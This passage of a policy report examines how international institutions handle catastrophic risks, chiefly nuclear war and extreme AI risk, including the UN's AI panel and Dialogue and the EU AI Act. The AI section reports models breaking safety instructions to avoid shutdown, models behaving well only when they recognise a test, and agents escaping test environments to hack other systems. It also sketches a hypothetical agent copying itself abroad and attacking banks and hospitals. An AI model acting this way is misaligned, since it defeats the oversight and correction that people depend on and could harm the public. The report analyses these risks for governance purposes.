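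Institutions had not improved enough to justify the fall in concern about pandemics and biorisks between the UN's two surveys. The new alert level was in force, but WHO had lost its largest donor, the annex was unfinished, and the working group had not completed its work. The historical record does not support less concern either. Influenza and coronavirus pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2019, about once every 25 years on average, and a few years without a pandemic do not make the next one less likely.

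WHO declared the Ebola emergency 23 days after the second survey closed, and its staff estimated that the virus had already been spreading while the survey was still open.

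## How do institutions deal with the risk of nuclear war?

More treaties and forums deal with nuclear war than with any other catastrophic risk, but most are stalled. In 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, and the main conference on the spread of nuclear weapons ended without agreement for the third time running. Very few institutions plan for the famine that a nuclear war could cause in countries that took no part in it.

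### An old risk with its own diplomats

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946, so UN reformers usually treat them as a peace issue rather than an emerging risk. As a result, the subject stays with disarmament diplomats, whose job is to limit or abolish the weapons. The food ministries and aid agencies that would have to deal with the aftermath of a nuclear war seldom take part.

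The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which objected to this separation, suggested assessing how much money nuclear weapons divert from problems such as climate change and inequality. It also acknowledged that people in many parts of the world worry more about small arms, which helps explain why nuclear war does not automatically come first under the heading of catastrophic risk.

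### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five members that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return for this and for the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, the other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

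Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York and ended with an eight-page draft that they could not agree on. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided on 22 May not to put it forward for adoption. A major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

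The 2015 NPT review conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 one over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. Leaving Iran out of the 2026 document might have saved it, but Viet said other sections were also in difficulty. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

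Viet called the third failure "disastrous". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Little has changed legally, because the treaty and the inspections continue without a final document. The political damage is harder to measure, but states without nuclear weapons now have less reason to believe that the five nuclear-weapon states will keep their side of the bargain.

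### Bans on testing and possession

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. No other country announced a nuclear test between 1999 and the end of 2025. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing, but his energy secretary then said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

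The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans their possession. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. So did the members of NATO, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports.

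The parties to the nuclear ban treaty reached consensus with little difficulty without the nuclear powers. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes their attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", the doctrine that nuclear weapons prevent war by making it too destructive to risk. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty may slowly make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but it has not yet removed any warheads.

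### Russia and the United States without limits

Russia and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. New START, the treaty they signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Most of the treaty's verification had therefore ended before it expired in February 2026.

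President Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not turn the offer into a treaty. The president of the UN General Assembly said that there were now no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, allAfrica reported. This slightly simplifies the history, because the first limits on missiles lapsed in 1977, their replacement never came into force, and for several years the two sides kept to both voluntarily. They could do so again, but each would have to judge the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites and spies, and either could stop without notice.

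A successor to New START would be harder to negotiate than the original. The United States wants China included, while China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing, has refused to join such talks.

### The limits of the Security Council

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes, but its five permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter requires a state involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force. In practice, permanent members vote even on their own conduct, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. All five would have to ratify any change to the Charter, so each can also block any attempt to weaken its veto.

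The Advisory Board proposed that if the Council could not or would not act on a threat to security, the matter should pass immediately to the General Assembly. The board also wanted the Council or the Assembly to commit in advance to act if any state used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. This commitment might make a nuclear threat more politically damaging to the state making it. But the Assembly can only recommend sanctions, and even without vetoes, the Council would have no safe way to use force against a country with thousands of warheads.

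### Would majority voting revive the Conference on Disarmament?

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, decides everything by consensus, including what to discuss. The last treaty it agreed on was the chemical weapons ban, in 1992. For many years Pakistan has blocked talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, because a freeze would lock in India's larger stocks. The Advisory Board therefore proposed "qualified majority voting", which requires more than a simple majority, but it did not name a threshold.

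A threshold of two-thirds of all members, or 44 votes, would mostly weaken lone objectors. Pakistan could no longer prevent negotiations by itself and would have to defend its position on the details of a draft. But 22 states could still block a decision. The nine nuclear-armed states and the American allies that stayed away from the ban treaty conference hold 27 seats, so together they could stop anything they all disliked.

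The test ban is a good indication of what would follow from changing the rules of the Conference on Disarmament. In 1996 India blocked the text in the Conference, and its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This produced a treaty and, eventually, a monitoring network, but India did not sign and the treaty is still not in force. Since a majority can already take this route whenever it likes, changing the Conference's rules would achieve rather little.

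The Conference on Disarmament could abandon its consensus rule only by consensus, and states that rely on the veto this gives them would refuse. The rule protects what Pakistan regards as its defence against a stronger neighbour, and the major powers do not want others to write rules for their arsenals. The rule is only one cause of the deadlock, since the Conference negotiated the chemical weapons ban under it when relations between the major powers were better.

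### A scientific panel on the effects

The General Assembly has made more progress on the less ambitious task of setting up a study of what a nuclear war would do. Ireland and New Zealand, in a coalition of 48 countries, introduced a resolution for the study, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). In the Assembly's disarmament committee on 1 November 2024, 144 states voted for the resolution and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) lists China among the supporters, while India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States abstained.

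The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), which the full Assembly adopted on 24 December, creates an independent panel of 21 unpaid experts appointed by the Secretary-General. The panel is to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, at local, regional and planetary scale. Its subjects include climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy. It has no mandate to estimate how likely a war is. The Advisory Board's proposed commission on nuclear risks would have come closer to that, by identifying the most likely paths to nuclear use and advising nuclear-armed states on them.

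Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the IAEA, chairs the panel. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), she told governments that the last such UN study dated from 1988. The panel first met in September 2025 and divided into three working groups on the physical effects of explosions, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the further damage to economies, governments and infrastructure. It consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists sessions in Geneva that September. The final report is due in 2027.

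The panel's objectivity will matter a great deal given who voted against it, because the nuclear powers would find it easy to dismiss a panel that appeared to have reached its conclusion in advance. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, told reporters at the first meeting that he hoped to show nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) describes him as co-deputy chair, though Cetto named only the British health researcher Andrew Haines as vice-chair. Tomonaga's experience is directly relevant, but the main published famine estimates do not show extinction.

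### How many people would starve?

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They assumed that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. They fed the resulting cooling into models of crops and fisheries and calculated how many people each country could no longer feed. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

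| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

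The numbers in the last column depend heavily on assumptions about what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, that half of the crops now fed to animals go to people instead, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gives the rest nothing. In the smallest war, world production of calories falls by only about 7 per cent. If that loss were shared evenly, nobody would need to starve. Most of the 255 million go hungry because their countries can no longer import food. The models leave out some harms, including radioactive contamination and the loss of fuel and fertiliser.

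In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest of these wars and found that most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to cause lasting cooling. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little fuel and simulated the fire for less than an hour. The Los Alamos team repeated the work with more fuel and stood by its conclusion.

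Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that fires were strong enough to lift soot very high only where there was a lot of fuel per square metre. The bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not. Nobody has good figures for how much would burn in a modern city of concrete, plastic and vehicles, or for how many targets would be cities.

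This uncertainty makes it unclear whether a regional war would count as a global catastrophe, because at 5 million tonnes of soot the estimated deaths are only about 3 to 4 per cent of humanity. Salisbury CND's *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) notes that the US National Academies published a study of the environmental effects in 2025, their first comprehensive one since 1985. The UN panel could help most by having the rival teams model the same war in the same cities, since averaging the published estimates would hide the disagreement.

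### Warning, prevention and relief

No international body watches for the start of a nuclear war. Countries run their own missile warning systems, and leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. Hotlines and agreements to announce missile tests reduce the danger from false alarms, but mainly between particular pairs of rivals. Monitoring for signs that a country may be building a bomb is much better organised, though it depends on access for inspectors. Arete News reports that the IAEA lost continuous knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium in the recent war, which Tehran said had made inspections impossible.

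Past efforts cut the world's nuclear warheads by 80 per cent, from 63,632 in 1985 to 12,705 in 2022, according to the Advisory Board. Most of the cuts came from decisions in Washington and Moscow. But the potential harm does not fall in proportion to the number of warheads. On the higher soot estimates, 250 weapons could starve two billion people, and New START allowed its two parties more than 3,000 deployed warheads between them. The number of warheads worldwide is now expected to grow.

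Mitigation is the weakest of the three. Rhodes and Kemp's finding that there was very little provision for survivors applies even more to countries outside the war, which might lose their food imports even if no bombs fell on them. When the UN panel consulted governments and campaigners, they discussed food shortages far from the fighting. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), the uses they suggested for the panel's findings were risk reduction, confidence-building and disarmament talks, but not food planning.

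Grain reserves in a country without nuclear weapons would hardly tempt anyone else to start a nuclear war. Some governments and campaigners may worry that planning for survivors makes nuclear war look acceptable, but that is a poor reason for such a country to go unprepared. In 2024, Morgan Rivers and colleagues modelled severe losses of sunlight and found that adapting food production quickly and keeping trade open could prevent much of the famine. They could not show that governments would keep trading in such a crisis.

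The General Assembly has already asked the World Food Programme, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization to support the panel. They could use its results to work out which importing countries would run short of food first and what exporters would have to promise in advance. This planning doesn't require the consent of a nuclear-armed state, although several of the largest grain exporters have nuclear weapons and could be at war themselves.

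## How do institutions deal with extreme risks from AI?

The UN now has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments on AI, but neither can give orders to a state or a company. The European Union's AI law was the only international arrangement in place in December 2026 that could impose obligations on developers. No institution was responsible for bringing governments and companies together if an AI system caused a crisis in several countries at once.

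### From one paragraph to two UN bodies

In 2023 the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism called the risks of unregulated AI "even existential", but most of its complaints were about the existing rules, which differed from region to region, lagged far behind the private sector and gave poorer countries little say. It asked for common standards, developed through a series of dialogues between governments, companies and civil society under the UN.

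Later that year Guterres appointed a separate group of 39 specialists, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN. It also considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce. It did not recommend one, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

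In September 2024, governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, the two ideas that demanded least of them, in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. The Compact's aim is to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). Governments acknowledged new risks to humanity in the Compact, but did not mention catastrophe or extinction.

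The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus on 26 August. It gives the Global Dialogue on AI Governance seven subjects, most of them about development, human rights and access to technology. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight" come closest to extreme risk. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days.

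### What the panel may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

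The UN AI panel summarises existing research in a yearly report and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It also has no right to test models or see companies' internal results. This is a serious limit, because the panel found that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the test data that government experts receive.

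The panel also cannot study military uses of AI, an exclusion that negotiators widened. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied it only to the resolution. The United Nations text of 17 July extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and governments kept that wording. The panel can therefore examine whether AI might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not whether it might help an army make one, although both could use the same model.

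Other forums deal with military AI, and have produced more declarations than rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026, but governments had not agreed on one when he renewed his call for controls in Geneva in July 2026. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. After President Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). These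 pledges require little change from nuclear powers, since none is known to want a machine to make the final decision. They also do not settle how far a leader with minutes to decide may rely on an AI system's assessment of an incoming attack, and no inspector could check the software.

### Is the panel independent?

Governments disagreed about the independence of the UN's AI panel from the start. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

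The members' appointment in February 2026 was also contentious. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The panel can do neither, so the objection makes more sense as resistance to a first step towards international rules. Ukraine abstained, saying the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

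A week after the panel published its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised different problems in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) but not the amounts or conditions. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the panel's report did not include the declarations. Tucker and colleagues also could not tell whether governments might filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

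The panel partly answers this last point in its disclaimer, where it claims full discretion over the content. The complaint about undisclosed interests is stronger, and the panel could resolve it by publishing the declarations. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel emphasises catastrophic risk without explaining how it ranked its subjects. The panel should have explained its ranking, but it emphasises catastrophic risk less than they suggest. Only one of the panel's seven chapters on particular domains is mainly about security and control, and the others cover subjects such as jobs, schools and human rights.

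### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary gives no probability for such an outcome. The UN panel wrote this first report in about three months.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. The panel is mainly concerned about agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

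Testing may not reveal the problem, because some models can recognise a test and could behave well only when they do. As models get better at recognising tests, a good result becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The panel also points to a feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up the arrival of systems that are harder to control.

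A laboratory test designed to elicit disobedience from a model cannot show how often models would disobey in ordinary use. But within months, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each disclosed incidents outside such tests in which AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026. Neither case was a catastrophe, but in both the agents exceeded limits their developers had set.

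The panel's firmest evidence on misuse concerned cyberattacks. In April 2026 developers and large companies began using unreleased models to find flaws in common software. One model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems, so the developers gave access only to selected organisations.

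The panel was much less certain about biological weapons. It wrote that AI was steadily lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the danger and the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic "remain poorly understood". This finding is useful because it identifies research that governments could fund.

A second international report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), covers much of the same ground as the UN panel's. Its three named authors and over 100 other contributors reviewed the evidence at the request of the countries that had attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation, because Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report for several of its statements about control. The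 UN panel's main addition is political, since governments from every region appointed its members.

### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The panel presented its findings to the first Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and more than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Shortly before the meeting, Bengio said in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

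Delegates spent much of their time on other concerns. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

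Neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse is among them. Governments had not put safety first in the consultations before the meeting either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

**Developing countries** have good reasons for their order of priorities. Most have no company capable of building a leading model, so they can do little to prevent a loss of control, but they could lose out economically without computing power or trained staff. In Geneva the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. Building capacity and preparing for a catastrophe also overlap more than the rankings suggest. The panel found that poorer countries are especially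 exposed to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to cope with an attack. Training the people who protect a hospital's computers, for example, serves both aims.

The United States sent working-level officials, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. Its leaders' absence matters more than most other countries' would have, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. It was also building its own coalition, and at a summit in Washington in June, 34 other countries had joined it in a statement favouring rapid AI development.

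**China**, which has another 15 per cent of that computing power, supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. China presents it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. For developing countries, it could rival the UN Dialogue, with the advantage that China can offer technology as well as discussion.

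The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

### Who can oblige a developer to act?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*,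 2026). The maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion for a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the yearly rate the UN panel gives for Anthropic.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who think a research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the law is weakest at a dangerous stage of a model's development.

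The US and Chinese governments can reach the leading developers more directly, through their own laws. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. But Tucker and colleagues recount that in the same month the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The EU could only have removed them from its own market. China has binding domestic rules on generative AI.

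The United States and China have agreed on little that could be enforced. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The channel does not require companies to report anything to either government, but it could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other, which would be valuable even if the two never agreed on any rules.

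In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is much smaller than the UN, but it includes the United States, China and the EU, so it covers nearly all the leading developers. However, its agreements are only political promises. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That would delay the measure that could bind developers in Britain.

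| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Can it oblige a developer to act? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | First full report due in 2027 | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Next meeting in May 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers in force since August | Yes, if the developer offers a model in the EU |
| US and Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | No |
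| National law in the United States and China | In force, with wide government discretion in the US case | Yes |

### Identification, reduction and mitigation

**Identification** is improving but depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The US government's testing centre has voluntary agreements with five large developers to examine models before release. The UN panel's yearly cycle is also slow for its subject. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would multiply by 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the Geneva meeting and the next Dialogue. The panel can issue briefs in the meantime, but its first suggested topics include the environment and child safety, not loss of control.

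**Reduction** relies on developers' own safety policies, EU law and decisions by the US and Chinese governments. The panel notes that companies have held back models that crossed their risk thresholds, but that each company sets its own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. A company that delays a model also risks falling behind a competitor. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage, which is the best argument for an international agreement among the few countries where the leading developers work.

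**Mitigation** has received the least attention. Repairing software before attackers find its flaws and making ordinary preparations for power or communications outages will limit the damage from some incidents. Countries have not agreed on how to stop an AI system that is already causing harm across borders. The low ranking for AI preparedness in the UN's 2026 survey is easier to defend than the one asteroids received in 2024.

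### Who would call the meeting?

Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American company copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and began breaking into banks and hospitals. The company would probably be the first to know. It could shut down its own computers, but it would need help from the firms and governments that controlled the other servers. If EU law covered the model, the company would have to report the incident to the European Commission. It would have no international duty to warn the other affected countries.

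After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed within months on a treaty that requires them to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects might cross borders. Health officials have a 24-hour rule for reporting outbreaks, and astronomers have thresholds for issuing asteroid warnings. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI, so a government whose hospitals were failing because of an AI incident might learn the cause from the news.

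The UN Secretary-General could use existing powers to bring governments and companies together, as Guterres did over food and energy prices in 2022. But he could not make an American company attend, and the United States and China could each veto action by the Security Council. The scientific panel could explain what was known, but it has no emergency role and its members have other jobs. The channel between the United States and China would connect the two most important governments but leave out all the others. In practice, the US government would probably decide whom to contact, because it could give orders to the company.

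Governments could improve on this without creating an agency. They could each name an official whom other governments can reach at any hour, require developers to report an escaped system within a day, and practise the response together. The Manchester Compact's proposed section on disclosing incidents would be a suitable place to commit to these steps. The plan would also have to allow for models that developers have published for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so an emergency meeting about one of these models would have to concentrate on protecting the systems under attack.

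## Should catastrophic risk have its own place in the UN?

No UN office is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole, so reformers have proposed a council, an expert panel and a foresight office. The strongest case is for a small office that would compare hazards and look for dangers nobody is watching, because it would need no power over other bodies, while the case for a council that directs those bodies is much weaker. Any new body would start during a severe funding shortage, and in early December 2026 the UN did not know who its leader would be in January.

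### Clusters of rules and the gaps between them

The argument for a common mandate relies heavily on Rhodes and Kemp's map of treaties and organisations. Rhodes and Kemp found clusters of rules on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons, though they doubted that many of these rules worked. They found more gaps than effective policy on catastrophic uses of AI, asteroids, solar geoengineering, giant eruptions, unknown risks, inequality and much of ecological collapse.

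Some of the gaps have narrowed since the map was published in 2019. Governments have created a scientific panel on AI, and the asteroid warning procedure has had its first real use. But the UN still has no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, comes closest, but Rhodes and Kemp question its mandate and effectiveness in this field because it concentrates on smaller natural hazards. Reformers who say the UN system is poorly prepared cite, among other sources, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a study published by UNDRR itself.

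Gaps alone do not justify a common body, since governments could fill them with separate treaties, such as one on geoengineering. A common body is justified only if it can do work that no specialised body can. Rhodes and Kemp cautiously suggested that a coordination body for the whole UN system could be useful if acting against one catastrophic risk might make another worse.

In a few cases, measures against one danger already seem to create another. Asteroid defense planners are studying nuclear explosives, which disarmament diplomats want to abolish. Solar geoengineering could limit extreme warming but would add a new danger if a war interrupted it. Sending samples of a dangerous virus to more laboratories speeds up vaccine research but increases the number of places where an accident could happen. Specialists in each field have good reasons to focus mainly on their own side of the problem.

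Rhodes and Kemp recommended studying such conflicts, exploring treaties on worst cases, developing policies that deal with several risks at once, researching how underlying weaknesses and hazards affect each other, and expanding the UN's capacity for foresight and coordination. Most of this is research and planning, which a modest office could do.

### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our...*, blames much of the neglect on human psychology. Day heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University's policy research centre. He begins with "presentist bias", the habit of favouring the present over the future. Elections strengthen this bias because governments answer to today's voters, not to children or people not yet born.

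People also judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This fits the fall in concern about pandemics between the UN's two surveys, as COVID-19 receded. It also leads people to underrate catastrophes that have never happened. A third problem is scope neglect. People find it hard to care a thousand times more about a disaster that is a thousand times worse, and the suffering of a few individuals can seem more real than that of millions.

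Day also refers to the "tragedy of the uncommons", a term from the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see the damage building up and may learn to manage it. People get no such practice with rare catastrophes, because by the time the first one happens, it may be too late to learn. The threat of punishment is also weak, since the courts and governments that would hold someone responsible might not survive.

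Even a government that understood all this might not pay for protection. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and reduces the world's expected losses by $30 billion. The United States, with roughly a quarter of the world economy, would receive about $7.5 billion of that benefit. A country with 3 per cent would receive $0.9 billion. Neither would gain by paying for the measure alone, although all countries together would gain $20 billion.

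If the measure cost only $5 billion, the largest country would gain even if it paid the whole cost, and the others could wait for it to do so. Asteroid defence is rather like this, since NASA's deflection test cost about $325 million, which one rich country could easily afford. The free-rider problem is therefore worst for expensive protection whose benefits are widely spread, such as grain reserves for several continents.

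These explanations do not fit every hazard. Governments have thought about nuclear war for eighty years, and the main obstacle there is distrust among the nuclear powers. The explanations also do not show that a UN body would do better, because the same governments, with the same voters, would control it. A new body would need features that counter particular weaknesses. A report due on a fixed date would make governments return to a subject they had forgotten. Compulsory contributions, with a set share for each state, would reduce free-riding, at least if states paid.

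In his study for Together First, Sam Daws cautioned that diplomats seldom use the words "catastrophic risk", even when they are working on one. If an agency's documents don't use the term, that is therefore not evidence that the agency neglects the subject.

### A council, a panel or an office

The proposed bodies differ mainly in how much power they would have.

| Design | What it could do | What would limit it |
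|---|---|---|
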